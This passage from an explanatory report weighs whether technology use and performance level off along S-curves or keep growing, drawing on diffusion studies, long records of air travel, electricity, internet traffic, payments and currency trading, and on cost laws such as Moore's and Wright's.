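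If ε were below about 1.4, rising incomes alone would be enough to keep use growing. At Comin and Mestieri's value, use grows only if the technology keeps improving. The model assumes that it does, with a better vintage appearing at every moment, forever. The model is therefore a good explanation of why use might keep growing after adoption ends, but not evidence that any particular technology will keep improving. The logarithm is also an approximation around the date when the technology arrives, so the curve is least reliable long after that date.

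### Late arrival and lower use

International comparisons support treating adoption and use separately. Comin and Mestieri's 2017 study covers 25 technologies in 139 countries. Over two centuries, the lag between a technology's arrival in rich countries and in poor ones has shrunk, but the gap in intensity of use has widened. On average, non-Western countries used technologies at 47% of the Western intensity, after adjusting for national income.

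Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies, including digital and renewable-energy ones. They put the figure for developing economies at 53% of the level in advanced ones. The average delay before a technology arrived fell from 50 years for those invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000, and the gap in intensity for these newest technologies shows signs of closing. They also repeat the conclusion that the logistic curve fails once intensity is included, but they cite the 2008 article for it rather than testing it again.

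These gaps show that having a technology is a poor guide to how much a country uses it, but not whether use in the leading countries has a ceiling. In *Technology and Development*, Kenny and Yang updated CHAT and found that poorer countries have been catching up strongly in their use of consumer technologies per person, and more slowly in production technologies. Latecomers would catch up if use in the leading countries had levelled off, but also if it were still growing, only more slowly than their own. Growth slows with age on both the logistic curve and Comin and Mestieri's alternative, so convergence doesn't help to choose between them.

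### Why 120 other technologies did follow S-curves

Wagenvoort and colleagues call the S-curve shapes of their 120 technologies "remarkably universal", which seems to contradict the CHAT test. The simplest explanation, that the two studies used different curves, probably accounts for little of the conflict. The CHAT test used a symmetric logistic, while Wagenvoort and colleagues preferred an asymmetric curve. An asymmetric curve is most likely to fix the failures with implausible arrival dates, but these make up only 14% of the testable pairs. Wagenvoort and colleagues' curve is also only slightly asymmetric, and the ordinary logistic forecast the same technologies reasonably well.

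National data don't seem to be the problem by themselves either. Tankwa, Vazquez Bassat and colleagues (2025) analysed 27 national-level technology datasets and found the logistic to be a robust model of adoption. However, they chose datasets with good coverage over time and across regions. Fewer than a third of the national series in the larger HATCH collection passed Greene and colleagues' checks on fit quality. National S-curves are common in good data, but a forecaster can't assume that a randomly chosen national series will follow one.

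Differences in measurement explain more. Most of the quantities in the Oxford data are stocks of equipment, whereas CHAT also includes measures of activity, such as passenger-kilometres. A country can stop building railways while its trains carry more passengers every year. Dividing by population matters too. In Tanzania, the number of cars was rising even as cars per person fell. For this kind of reason, Tankwa (2026) warns in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* against treating stocks, annual additions and market shares as interchangeable. The explanation is not that shares level off and quantities don't, because quantities in the Oxford data fitted the curve about as well as shares did.

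The biggest difference is probably selection. Wagenvoort kept only series that had nearly reached their estimated ceilings, so technologies whose use was still growing with no sign of a ceiling were unlikely to be included. CHAT kept such technologies and counted many of them as failures.

The two teams also treated decline differently. The Oxford team cut each series off at its peak, so telegrams count as a completed S-curve. In the CHAT test, the obsolescence rule did not apply to telegrams because their fitted speed was negative in fewer than half of the countries. The countries where telegram use had declined therefore counted against the logistic. Comin and Hobijn later suggested cutting series off at their peaks as one way to study diffusion with CHAT. Doing this before the test would probably have removed many of the negative speeds.

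After allowing for selection, the two results are mostly compatible. Technologies that level off tend to do so along similar curves, and many national records of use hadn't levelled off, or had taken some other path, when the CHAT data ended in the early 2000s. Wagenvoort and colleagues offer their forecasting method for any technology that follows an S-curve, but a forecaster doesn't yet know whether a quantity that is still growing will follow one. Neither database shows how likely that is, because the Oxford team selected for levelling off and Comin and colleagues judged by eye which ceilings were rising. A better estimate would come from taking national series without filtering them for maturity, hiding the later decades, and checking whether a curve with a ceiling or one without forecasts those decades better.

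## Decades-long records of use

Air travel, electricity use, internet traffic, card payments and currency trading have all grown for decades and are still growing. In most of them, however, the growth rate has fallen a long way, and population and income account for much of the growth that remains.

| Activity | First value | Latest value | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air travel, world | 28 billion passenger-km (1950) | about 9.5 trillion (2025) | 15% in 1950–70, 9% in 1970–80, 5% in 1980–2019, 1.5% in 2019–25 |
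| Electricity, world | 6,100 TWh (1973) | 31,800 TWh (2025) | 3.4% in 1973–2000, 3.5% in 2000–10, 2.6% in 2010–25 |
| Internet traffic | 1 terabyte a month, US only (1990) | roughly 600 million terabytes a month, world (2024) | about 175% in 1990–2000 (US), 82% in 2002–07, 37% in 2007–17, about 25% in 2017–24 |
| Card payments, US | 24 billion (2000) | 188 billion (2024) | 10.7% in 2000–09, 8.0% in 2009–18, 6.2% in 2018–24 |
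| Currency trading, world | $0.54 trillion a day (1989) | $9.5 trillion a day (2025) | 12% in 1989–98, 9% in 1998–2007, 5% in 2007–16, 7% in 2016–25 |

### Air travel

The UN's International Civil Aviation Organization put world air travel at about 28 billion passenger-kilometres in 1950 and about 8.7 trillion in 2019. Annual growth slowed sharply until about 1980 and then stayed near 5%, so the record up to 2019 looks more like Comin and Mestieri's curve than a logistic one.

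In 2020 the pandemic cut air passenger traffic by about two thirds, and it did not pass its 2019 level until 2024. It rose another 5.3% in 2025 (Cyprus Mail, *Global air passenger demand hit record highs in 2025*, 2026), and in January 2026 it was 3.8% higher than a year earlier (the airline association IATA, 2026). The growth rate is broadly back to its long-term trend, as Travelling for Business says, but the level of traffic is still below that trend. Six years at the old rate would have put traffic 36% above its 2019 level by 2025, and it was about 9% above. Average growth to 2025 therefore depends heavily on the starting year, at 1.5% a year from 2019 and about 26% a year from 2020.

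Passenger-kilometres equal the seat-kilometres that airlines fly multiplied by the share of seats they fill. That share rose 0.1 percentage points to a record 83.6% in 2025, and it can't exceed 100%. Almost all the growth in passenger-kilometres came from flying more seats further, which has no such limit.

World population grew by about 1.4% a year between 1980 and 2019, so air travel per person grew by nearly 4% a year. World income per person grew roughly half as fast. Lower fares and new routes made it possible for travel to grow faster than income. But most people still don't fly in a given year, so much of the growth per person may come from adoption. International traffic grew by 7.1% in 2025 and domestic traffic by 2.4%, but neither figure separates new flyers from people who already flew. Total world air traffic is therefore weak evidence that use keeps growing after adoption ends.

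### Electricity

World electricity generation was about 6,100 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 1973, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). Generation grew roughly 8% a year in the 1950s and 1960s and has grown around 3% a year since. It reached 31,779 TWh in 2025, according to Ember, a think tank, as reported in Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reports that demand rose by 849 TWh that year. That increase is about a seventh of world generation in 1973.

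Electricity generation per person rose from about 1,560 kilowatt-hours in 1973 to about 3,860 in 2025, or 1.7% a year. Income per person grew at a similar rate, so generation per unit of income hardly grew. IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* also reports that electricity use has traditionally tracked economic growth closely. The IEA expects electricity use to grow faster than the economy until 2030, as electric vehicles, air conditioning, data centres and industry need more power. Its *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that demand will grow 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027.

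If those forecasts are right, growth will have sped up after decades at about 3%. A single S-curve can't describe growth that speeds up again after it has begun to slow. But emerging economies supplied an average of 95% of the growth in world demand over the past decade. While the world total grew steadily, demand had long been flat in rich countries, where nearly everyone had been connected for decades.

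### Internet traffic

Nobody has measured internet traffic in the same way throughout its history. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman estimated that American backbone networks carried about one terabyte a month at the end of 1990 and 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2000. Traffic roughly doubled each year, except in 1995 and 1996, when it grew about tenfold a year. Many people in the telecommunications industry thought the faster rate was normal. They still claimed that traffic was doubling every hundred days long after growth had slowed, and companies laid far more fibre than they needed.

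Cisco, which sells network equipment, estimated world traffic at 100 gigabytes a second in 2002, 2,000 in 2007 and 46,600 in 2017. The International Telecommunication Union put broadband traffic at roughly 7 zettabytes (7 billion terabytes) in 2024. The sources define traffic differently, so the growth rate since 2017 is approximate, but the slowdown is far too large to result from the different definitions. Internet traffic is the clearest of the five cases of growth that slows without yet approaching a ceiling.

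The number of internet users grew by about 6% a year between 2017 and 2024, so the rest of the growth in traffic, roughly 15 to 20% a year, came from more traffic per user. Cheaper transmission allowed people to move from text to pictures and then to video, and each step multiplied the data used per hour. Automated programs now make a large share of web requests, but video for human viewers accounts for most of the data. People can watch for only so many hours, and the eye can see only so much detail. Growth could continue past those limits only if machines exchanged far more data with each other, or people found a use that needs more data than video.

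### Card payments

Americans made 15.6 billion credit card payments and 8.3 billion debit card payments in 2000, according to the Federal Reserve, which didn't count most prepaid cards that year. The combined total was nearly eight times as large in 2024. Payments per person rose from about 85 a year to about 550, including payments by businesses and governments. Population growth explains little of the increase. The Chicago Fed calculated that adjusting for the number of consumers lowered annual growth in 2003–12 from 13.0% to 12.0% for debit cards and from 3.7% to 2.6% for credit cards.

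Card payments are a better test than air travel, because by 2008 almost every American consumer already had a card. Some of the later growth came from new places to pay, not just from cards replacing cash and cheques. Between 2012 and 2018, remote payments with general-purpose cards rose from 11.8 billion to 33.5 billion, while payments in person rose from 63.0 billion to 86.1 billion. Remote payments made up 16% of the total in 2012 but almost half of the increase. Some remote payments, such as subscriptions and other recurring or instalment payments, don't need the user to do anything, and these rose from 3.4 billion in 2015 to 5.8 billion in 2018.

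The value of American card payments grew from $5.52 trillion in 2015 to $11.50 trillion in 2024, or 8.5% a year. Inflation accounts for about 3 points of that growth and population growth for a little over half a point, leaving nearly 5% a year in real value per person. Card spending rose from about 30% to about 39% of GDP. The average payment rose from $54 to $61, but prices rose by about a third, so it shrank by around 15% in real terms as people used cards for smaller purchases.

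Aksonthung, Kosse and Mustafi (2026), in *Tap a card, pay by phone, but cash still holds its own*, report that the average card payment in advanced economies fell by 13% between 2018 and 2024, to $46. The value of all cashless payments there has generally levelled off relative to GDP, even though the number per person rose by 6% in 2024. A forecaster could therefore report saturation using value relative to GDP, or growth using the number of payments per person. Bank transfers make up 86% of the value of cashless payments, so that value is a poor guide to cards alone.

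Growth in the number of American card payments has slowed from decade to decade, but the number has not yet plateaued. People in advanced economies made an average of 361 card payments each in 2024, compared with 95 in emerging economies, so there is probably more room for growth outside the United States. Euro area card payments were still growing by 7.9% a year in the second half of 2025, when they reached 47.8 billion, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus outpaces euro area in shift to digital payments* (2026).

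### Currency trading

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) surveys currency trading every three years, in April. Daily turnover rose from $539 billion in 1989 to $9,510 billion in 2025, according to BIS (2025). Growth averaged 8.3% a year, which doubles turnover about every nine years. Turnover fell twice, by 19% between 1998 and 2001, after the euro ended trading between its members' old currencies, and by 5% between 2013 and 2016.

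Dividing turnover by world GDP removes the growth that comes from population, inflation and real incomes. The ratios in the table below compare a day's trading with a day's GDP. Spot trades are simple exchanges of one currency for another with prompt delivery, as opposed to swaps, forwards and options.

| Period | Growth in turnover per year | All trading relative to GDP | Spot trading relative to GDP |
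|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–98 | 12.3% | from 10 to 17 times | 6 times throughout |
| 1998–2007 | 9.0% | from 17 to 21 times | 6 times at both ends |
| 2007–16 | 4.8% | from 21 to 24 times | from 6 to 8 times |
| 2016–25 | 7.2% | from 24 to 30 times | from 8 to 9 times |

Of the 8.3% annual growth, about 5 points came from growth of the world economy in dollars, and only about 3 from more trading per dollar of GDP. Even the recent acceleration may be temporary. In April 2025, American tariff announcements set off trading that added more than $1.5 trillion a day, according to BIS's *Global FX markets when hedging takes centre stage* (2025). Without it, turnover would have been about 25 times GDP, the same as in 2013. This adjustment is slightly biased against 2025, since the 2022 survey also took place in volatile markets, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Still, the evidence that trading kept outgrowing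 GDP over the past decade depends heavily on one unusual month.

Most of the long-run growth in foreign-exchange trading came from traders using the same assets repeatedly. Spot trading grew about tenfold between 1989 and 2025, and all other trading about 28-fold. The largest category is the foreign-exchange swap, in which two parties exchange currencies and agree to reverse the exchange later. Most swaps last a week or less. An investor who protects a $100 million holding with one-week swaps generates $5.2 billion of turnover a year, while one who protects the same holding with three-month swaps generates $400 million. The amount of foreign assets in the world sets no fixed limit on how often investors can renew such contracts, although each renewal costs money.

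Companies outside finance accounted for only 7% of currency trading in 2019 and 5% in 2025, according to BIS's *OTC foreign exchange turnover in April 2025* (2025), although some may trade through financial subsidiaries. Another 13% of turnover in 2025 came from trades that banks made to shift risk between their own desks or simplify their portfolios. Currency trading has grown partly because financial firms trade more with each other and internally, so total turnover is a poor measure of how much currency people need.

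Automation made frequent trading cheaper, and cheap, liquid markets tend to attract more trading. But electronic trading made up 59% of turnover in 2025, almost the same share as in 2022, so a further shift from telephones to screens can't explain the latest rise. Trading by hedge funds and specialist trading firms, many of which use automated strategies, grew by 48% over those three years but contributed only 12% of the total increase.

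### Cheques, letters and landline calls

The use of some technologies grew for decades and then fell sharply. The number of cheques Americans wrote peaked in the mid-1990s, according to the Federal Reserve. Between 2003 and 2012 it fell by 7.6% a year, or 8.5% after adjusting for population. The decline later slowed to 5.9% a year between 2021 and 2024.

Between 2000 and 2024, the number of cheques fell by 78% but their total value fell by only 39% (about two thirds after inflation), because the average cheque rose from $945 to $2,653. Cards and electronic transfers replaced cheques for small payments first. In 2024 cheques made up 4% of American noncash payments by number and 17% by value.

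The US Postal Service handled about 7 billion pieces of mail in 1900 and about 213 billion in 2006, an average growth rate of roughly 3% a year for more than a century. The available records for cards and currency trading are much shorter. By 2024 the total had fallen to about 112 billion. First-class mail, which includes ordinary letters, peaked in 2001 and has since fallen by more than half. In 2000, the postal record was better evidence for open-ended growth than the card record is today.

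Use can also fall much faster than adoption. In Britain, the minutes people spent on landline calls roughly halved between 2012 and 2017, according to the regulator Ofcom, but the number of lines fell much less. Many households kept a line because their broadband came with it, and made their calls on mobile phones.

None of these records shows the long, stable plateau that an S-curve predicts. In each case, use fell as a rival took over. Cards are also just one way for Americans to pay, and phone-based transfers between bank accounts could one day displace them, as cards displaced cheques.

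### Electricity in rich countries

Electricity in rich countries is a different kind of counterexample, because no rival replaced it. Demand in advanced economies stagnated for 15 years. If population grew by 0.5% a year, use per person fell by about 7%. The IEA attributes the trend to more efficient equipment and industrial restructuring. Some of the restructuring presumably moved production abroad, in which case people in rich countries still used the electricity indirectly, through imported goods.

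This is the most direct evidence of these records against the idea that use keeps growing once everyone has a technology. People kept getting richer and buying new appliances, but efficiency gains offset the extra demand.

Growth then resumed, with American demand rising by 2.8% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025. The IEA expects it to grow by close to 2% a year until 2030, more than twice the rate of the past decade, with data centres accounting for about half of the growth. The European Union's recovery has been weaker, with growth of 1.6% in 2024 and 0.9% in 2025, and the IEA doesn't expect demand there to regain its 2021 level before 2028. Some of the recent growth was due to weather, including hot summers and cold winters, so two years of it are weak evidence of a lasting trend. Weather can have a large effect. In India, for example, growth fell from above 6% a year to 1.4% in 2025, largely because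 an early monsoon reduced the need for air conditioning and irrigation pumps.

The plateau in rich countries was nevertheless a poor guide to how much electricity people can use. China consumed about 9,500 TWh in 2025, or around 6,800 kWh per person. The European Union uses about 2,600 TWh, or 5,800 kWh per person. A forecast that capped China's use per person at the European level would already be wrong, partly because China has so much heavy industry. The point at which demand levels off depends on efficiency, industrial structure and the available uses of electricity, all of which can change.

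### The problem with choosing examples

Air travel and currency trading are examples of activities that have grown for decades. In 1990, cheques and letters would have been examples too, but their use has since fallen. A list of activities with long records of growth includes only those that kept growing, so even a long list can't show how often growth continues.

Suppose there are 100 kinds of use, and each has a 2% chance of peaking in any year. After 50 years, about 36 are still growing. An analyst who studies only these survivors may conclude that use has no ceiling, even though, at the same yearly risk, about 40% of them will peak in the next 25 years. The five activities at the start of this comparison are survivors of this kind. They show that use can grow for decades, and the card record shows that it can do so after nearly everyone has the technology, but they can't show how likely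 such growth is.

A study can just as easily introduce the opposite bias by keeping only technologies near their ceilings, as Wagenvoort and colleagues did. To avoid both biases, a researcher would have to start from a past date, for example by listing every kind of use that was growing in the statistical yearbooks of 1960 and following all of them to the present. The list would need to include series that governments later stopped publishing, because agencies tend to stop counting things that few people still do. The researcher would also have to choose the units in advance, including whether to divide by population or GDP, since cashless payments in advanced economies are levelling off by one measure and growing by another.

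Each record of use should be paired with a record of adoption. A test of whether use keeps growing after adoption ends should cover only the years after nearly everyone who will adopt has done so, which would exclude most of the history of world air travel. Related series shouldn't count as independent evidence, since the fall in cheques and part of the rise in cards are the same event. The researcher also needs a rule for plateaus that end. If ten flat years count as saturation, electricity use in rich countries saturated. If the rule also requires that growth never resumes, saturation can't be confirmed in any series, because a new use may always appear later.

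## Whether technical performance levels off

The US milk market has been saturated for generations, but milk has kept getting cheaper. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that its cost fell by an average of about 2% a year over 79 years. Use of a technology can also keep growing after its performance levels off. Airliners cruise at about the same speed as in the 1960s, roughly 800 to 950 km/h, yet world air travel has grown enormously since then.

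Technical performance levels off for different reasons than adoption does, such as a physical limit, a lack of new ideas or a lack of money for research. A saturated market can reduce research funding, since sales pay for research, but it does not limit how good the product can be.

### Performance and effort

Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, gave the best-known account of performance S-curves in 1986. He plotted performance against the effort engineers had put into a design, measured in money or working time. Early effort brings little improvement because nobody yet knows which approaches work. Gains per unit of effort then rise, and later fall as the design nears a physical limit. By then a rival design with a higher limit may be catching up, often after starting so poorly that established firms ignored it.

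Performance that follows an S-curve when plotted against effort needn't follow one when plotted against time. If performance is the square root of cumulative effort, raising it from 10 to 20 takes 300 units of effort, and raising it from 20 to 40 takes another 1,200, so the average gain per unit of effort halves. But if cumulative effort quadruples every decade, performance doubles every decade, and a chart against time shows exponential growth. Performance can also stop improving long before it reaches a physical limit, because people stop working on it.

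Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, list abandonment among the possible causes of maturity, along with limits of scale or complexity and a shortage of new ways to combine known components. They also note that a rival can change what buyers want. Makers of cathode-ray monitors competed on screen resolution until liquid-crystal displays offered compactness, and the effort they spent catching up on compactness was no longer available for improving resolution.

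In 1992, Clayton Christensen of Harvard examined Foster's idea in the disk-drive industry. Drive makers switched from ferrite to thin-film recording heads at very different points. Some kept improving ferrite heads well beyond the storage density at which others had given up on them. The ceiling a firm perceived therefore depended partly on its own engineers' judgement, which makes Foster's curve hard to use as a signal to switch.

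### The airspeed record

The essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the airspeed record as an example of successive S-curves. It describes three or four generations of engines, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. These are some of the official records:

| Year | Speed (km/h) | Engine |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 41 | piston engine with propeller |
| 1923 | 429 | piston engine with propeller |
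| 1934 | 709 | piston engine with propeller |
| 1939 | 755 | piston engine with propeller |
| 1945 | 976 | turbojet |
| 1956 | 1,822 | turbojet |
| 1965 | 3,332 | turbojet working partly as a ramjet |
| 1976 | 3,530 | turbojet working partly as a ramjet |

Propeller planes fit the pattern well. Their speed record rose by 280 km/h between 1923 and 1934 but by only 46 km/h in the next five years, because propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound. The first official jet record came six years later and was 29% higher. The fastest piston-engined plane reached 855 km/h in 2017, just 13% above the 1939 record, but by then most people still trying for records were racing enthusiasts with modified wartime fighters.

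The SR-71 Blackbird, an American spy plane, set the 1976 record. Its engines were a hybrid of a turbojet and a ramjet, which uses the plane's own speed instead of a compressor to compress incoming air. At 3.2 times the speed of sound, about 80% of the thrust came from the air inlet and exhaust system rather than the core turbojet, according to Osborn's *How Famous SR-71 Engine Hit Mach 3+ and Outran Missiles*.

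Heat was the main physical obstacle to higher speeds. The leading edges reached more than 260°C and the areas around the engines up to 560°C, according to Centrum.cz's *Nejslavnější americký špionážní letoun by bez pomoci Moskvy nikdy nevzlétl*. Ordinary aluminium alloys soften above 150°C, so the builders made 93% of the airframe from titanium, which was expensive and hard to work.

Heat made higher speeds harder to reach, but the record was not a hard limit. According to Correio do Estado's *Enquanto avião comercial voa a 800 km/h, NASA indica que SR-71 poderia*, the NASA engineer Tim Conners calculated in the 1990s that a modified SR-71 could reach about 4,280 km/h, 21% above the record. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests that a smart engineer could have worked out that ramjets max out at around 3,500 km/h. If Conners was right, that limit is too low.

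Money seems to have mattered at least as much. According to Osborn's *How Did The Famous SR-71 Blackbird Reach Mach 3.2?*, the US government retired the plane in the 1990s because it was expensive and seemed redundant. Critics argued that the older, slower U-2 could do the same work. By 2026 nobody made the SR-71's special fuel any more, and its ground equipment had been gone for decades, according to Centrum.cz's *Vrátí se SR-71 Blackbird do vzduchu?* Even repeating the 1976 flight would now be a large project.

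The plateau also depends on which aircraft count. The 1976 record is for jet-powered landplanes, according to *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*, the flight's entry on the website of the FAI, the federation that certifies aviation records. A crewed rocket plane, the X-15, had already flown at 7,274 km/h in 1967 after a bomber carried it into the air. In 2004 an uncrewed NASA aircraft passed 10,000 km/h with a scramjet, a ramjet in which the air stays supersonic throughout. So a faster technology exists, but since 1976 nobody has paid to turn it into a crewed plane that takes off from a runway.

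### Long waits and sudden jumps

The marketing scholars Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the S-curve account in 2005 on 14 technologies from four markets. Most went for long periods without improving and then jumped, rather than tracing a single S. Some pairs of old and new technologies crossed in performance several times, others never crossed, and the new one did not reliably start below the old. Foster's account implies instead that a new technology starts below the old one, crosses it once and stays ahead.

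Sood and Tellis describe how gas-discharge lamps stagnated for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, gas-discharge lamps improved enough to retake the lead. A manager who mistook the long plateau for the top of an S-curve would have abandoned the better technology.

The 2012 study extended the work to 25 technologies in six markets, with 804 technology-years of data. Sood and his co-authors built a model called Step And Wait, which predicts the size of each improvement and the wait before it. They compared it with eight other models, including exponential, logistic, Bass and Gompertz curves, and gave the smooth curves the same explanatory variables for a fair comparison. Step And Wait predicted better than the traditional methods. Technologies with more competitors improved in smaller steps and after longer waits, contrary to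 the common belief that competition speeds up progress. Technologies with long average waits kept improving in large steps.

Some of this irregularity probably comes from the way people record performance. The best product on sale stays the best until someone launches a better one, so the record has flat stretches even if laboratories make smooth progress. Performance that rises in steps can still grow exponentially in the long run. If each step doubles performance and the average wait is four years, performance grows by about 19% a year. But if steps arrive at random, about one wait in twelve will last more than ten years, and a chart that covers only that decade will look like saturation.

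Sood and colleagues also concluded that Moore's law doesn't generalise, because it didn't hold for every technology even within a single market. However, they tested it as a smooth exponential in performance, and the best evidence for steady progress is about cost.

### Steady percentage falls in cost

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) collected the costs and production volumes of 62 technologies, from chemicals and beer to computer memory, over periods of 10 to 39 years. It backtested six proposed laws on these records. A law in which cost falls exponentially over time did almost as well as the best of the six. Computers followed the same pattern as the other technologies but improved faster.

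Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, mostly from the same database. The table converts some of their estimates into percentages.

| Technology | Years of data | Average change in cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% |
| Hard disk drives | 20 | −44% |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 37 | −36% |
| Solar modules | 34 | −10% |
| Black-and-white televisions | 22 | −7% |
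| Electric cookers | 22 | −2% |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +14% |

They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + average yearly change + random shock.

In this model, a technology that has a bad year continues from its new level rather than returning to its old trend line. If a forecaster estimates the trend by averaging the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error grows in proportion to τ + τ²/m. The first term comes from accumulated shocks, and the second from error in the estimated trend. Farmer and Lafond mostly used m = 5. Twenty years ahead, the two terms are then 20 and 80, so error in the estimated trend contributes four times as much to the expected squared error as the shocks do. The errors for technologies as different as milk and transistors followed the same distribution once they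 had been scaled for each technology's volatility.

Technologies whose costs fell faster also had more variable yearly changes in cost. The logarithm of DRAM's cost fell by an average of 0.45 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.38. If these yearly changes are normally distributed, DRAM's cost fails to fall in about one year in eight, even when the underlying trend stays the same.

Farmer and Lafond used the method to estimate a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013, when the price was $0.82 per watt. By 2025 Chinese factories were selling modules for roughly $0.10 per watt. The price had fallen, as forecast, but by about 16% a year, faster than the long-run trend of 10%.

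These studies show that technologies that get cheaper normally do so at a steady percentage rate, but they can't show how many technologies get cheaper. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear power, crude oil and American corn, because the improvement wasn't statistically significant. They also note that the price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no trend. Because the two studies share most of their data, they count as little more than one piece of evidence.

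Most of the records are also too short to show a gradual change in the rate of improvement. If a cost's annual decline slowed from 10% to 7% over 15 years, its plot on a logarithmic scale would look nearly straight, particularly with noisy data. Farmer and Lafond suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less, since computers improved faster than exponentially over longer periods.

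The conflict with Sood and Tellis is smaller than it looks, because they tracked physical measures of individual technologies, while the cost studies tracked the price of a unit of output, regardless of which design produced it. The cost of a solar module depends on silicon, cells, glass, factories and wages. Improvements in each come in irregular steps at different times, so the total cost falls much more smoothly than the cost of any one of them.

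### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He changed this to every two years in 1975, and a popular version uses 18 months. The choice matters a great deal. Over ten years the three versions give about a thousandfold, a 32-fold and a hundredfold increase. As a general law about cost, Moore's law is

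p = p₀ × e^(−μt)

where p is the cost of one unit, p₀ is the cost at the start, t is time in years and μ is a constant rate of decline.

The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright had proposed a different law in 1936. He found that the cost of building an aircraft fell by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled:

p = B × x^(−w)

where x is the number of units ever produced, and B and w are constants. With w = 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. Wright studied cheaper manufacture of a fixed design, not improvement from new designs, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out. Later researchers extended his formula to whole industries, where both happen at once.

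The two laws seem to say different things about why costs fall. In Moore's, time is enough. In Wright's, someone has to make the product, and the usual explanation is that producers learn by doing. But suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, so that x = A × e^(gt). Substituting this into Wright's law gives

p = B × A^(−w) × e^(−wgt)

which is Moore's law with μ = wg. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out decades ago. Nagy and colleagues confirmed that it describes real industries. Cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the measured values of w clustered tightly around μ/g.

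Wright's law was the most accurate in one set of backtests, with Moore's law close behind and weaker mainly over long horizons. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and when one law was far too optimistic or pessimistic, the other usually was too. The advantage may be even smaller in practice, because Wright's law predicts cost at a given level of production, so forecasters also have to predict production, which adds more error.

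Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts once a market fills up. Suppose production has been growing at a continuous rate of 20% a year. Cumulative production then equals five years of current output and doubles every 3.5 years, and with w = 0.32 each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. If annual production now stops growing, the next three doublings take 5, 10 and 20 years. Under Wright's law, costs therefore keep falling but ever more slowly, while under Moore's law they still fall by 20% every 3.5 years.

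Records in which production grew throughout don't show which is right. Nagy and colleagues note that annual production rarely fell much in their data. The direction of causation is also unclear, because lower costs attract buyers, which raises production.

Space launch shows how much a forecast from Wright's law depends on demand. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that launch costs have followed the law closely. Its central scenario assumes that the payload sent into orbit keeps growing by 13.3% a year, as it did between 2010 and 2025. The average cost of launching a kilogram then falls from about $3,800 today to $1,600 at the end of the decade and $300 in 2040. If demand stalls, the law predicts a much slower fall.

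### Turning S-curves into an exponential

A chain of S-curves can add up to exponential growth. Suppose a new technology takes over every 20 years, and each has a ceiling ten times as high as the previous one's. The combined record rises in waves but grows by an average of 12% a year for as long as the pattern holds. More generally, if each ceiling is R times the previous one and replacements are T years apart, the long-run growth rate is ln(R)/T.

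The growth is exponential only if that ratio stays constant. If the gaps between replacements lengthen from 20 years to 30 and then 45, average growth drops from 12% a year to 8% and then 5%. If each new ceiling is higher than the last by a fixed amount instead of a fixed multiple (10, 20, 30, 40), the record follows a straight line on an ordinary scale. If no replacement comes, the record levels off at the last ceiling.

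A replacement also has to start close enough to the old technology's performance. If the old technology has stopped improving, a replacement that improves by 30% a year needs nearly nine years to catch up from a tenth of its performance, and under three years from half. Until then, somebody has to pay for a product that performs worse, either because it is better in some other way or because they expect it to win eventually. Governments at war paid for jet engines, which were already ahead by the time of the first official jet record.

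The mathematics of S-curves does not guarantee that a replacement technology will arrive on time or perform well enough at the start. Jets replaced propellers almost as soon as gains in the propeller record slowed, and someone extrapolating in 1965 could reasonably have expected another such replacement. A forecaster who relies on the next S-curve should be able to name the technology, say how well it performs now and explain who will pay for its development.

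An analyst who decides in hindsight what counts as a new technology can divide almost any rising performance record into successive S-curves. The SR-71's engine could count as a late turbojet or an early ramjet, and the choice changes both the number of curves and their ceilings. The claim that progress follows successive S-curves is testable only if the analyst defines the generations of technology before looking at the performance data.

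### Clock speed, transistors and computation per dollar

Computer chips show that one technology can level off and keep improving at the same time, depending on the measure. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 0.74 megahertz in 1971, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. That is growth of about 30% a year. The leading desktop processors that Intel and AMD sold in 2025 peaked at about 5.7 gigahertz, so clock speed had grown by only about 2% a year since 2004. (One Intel model from 2024 reached 6.2 gigahertz.)

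Heat also limited how fast a chip's clock could run. A chip's power consumption rises in proportion to its clock speed and to the square of its voltage. For decades, engineers could lower the voltage whenever they shrank the transistors, so the clock could run faster without producing more heat per square millimetre. This stopped working in the early 2000s, because transistors designed for still lower voltages leaked too much current when switched off. Engineers kept shrinking transistors but used the extra ones to do more calculations at the same time.

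Transistor counts have kept growing. Nvidia's top graphics processor had 222 million transistors in 2004. Its Rubin processor for AI data centres, presented in January 2026, has 336 billion. That is growth of about 40% a year, or a doubling every two years, the rate Moore predicted in 1975.

But Rubin joins two large pieces of silicon in one package, while Nvidia's H100 from 2022 had 80 billion transistors on a single piece. From the H100 to Rubin, the transistor count grew by about 45% a year per package but only a little over 20% a year per piece of silicon. Joining more pieces can keep the count per package rising for a while, but each additional piece costs money and uses power.

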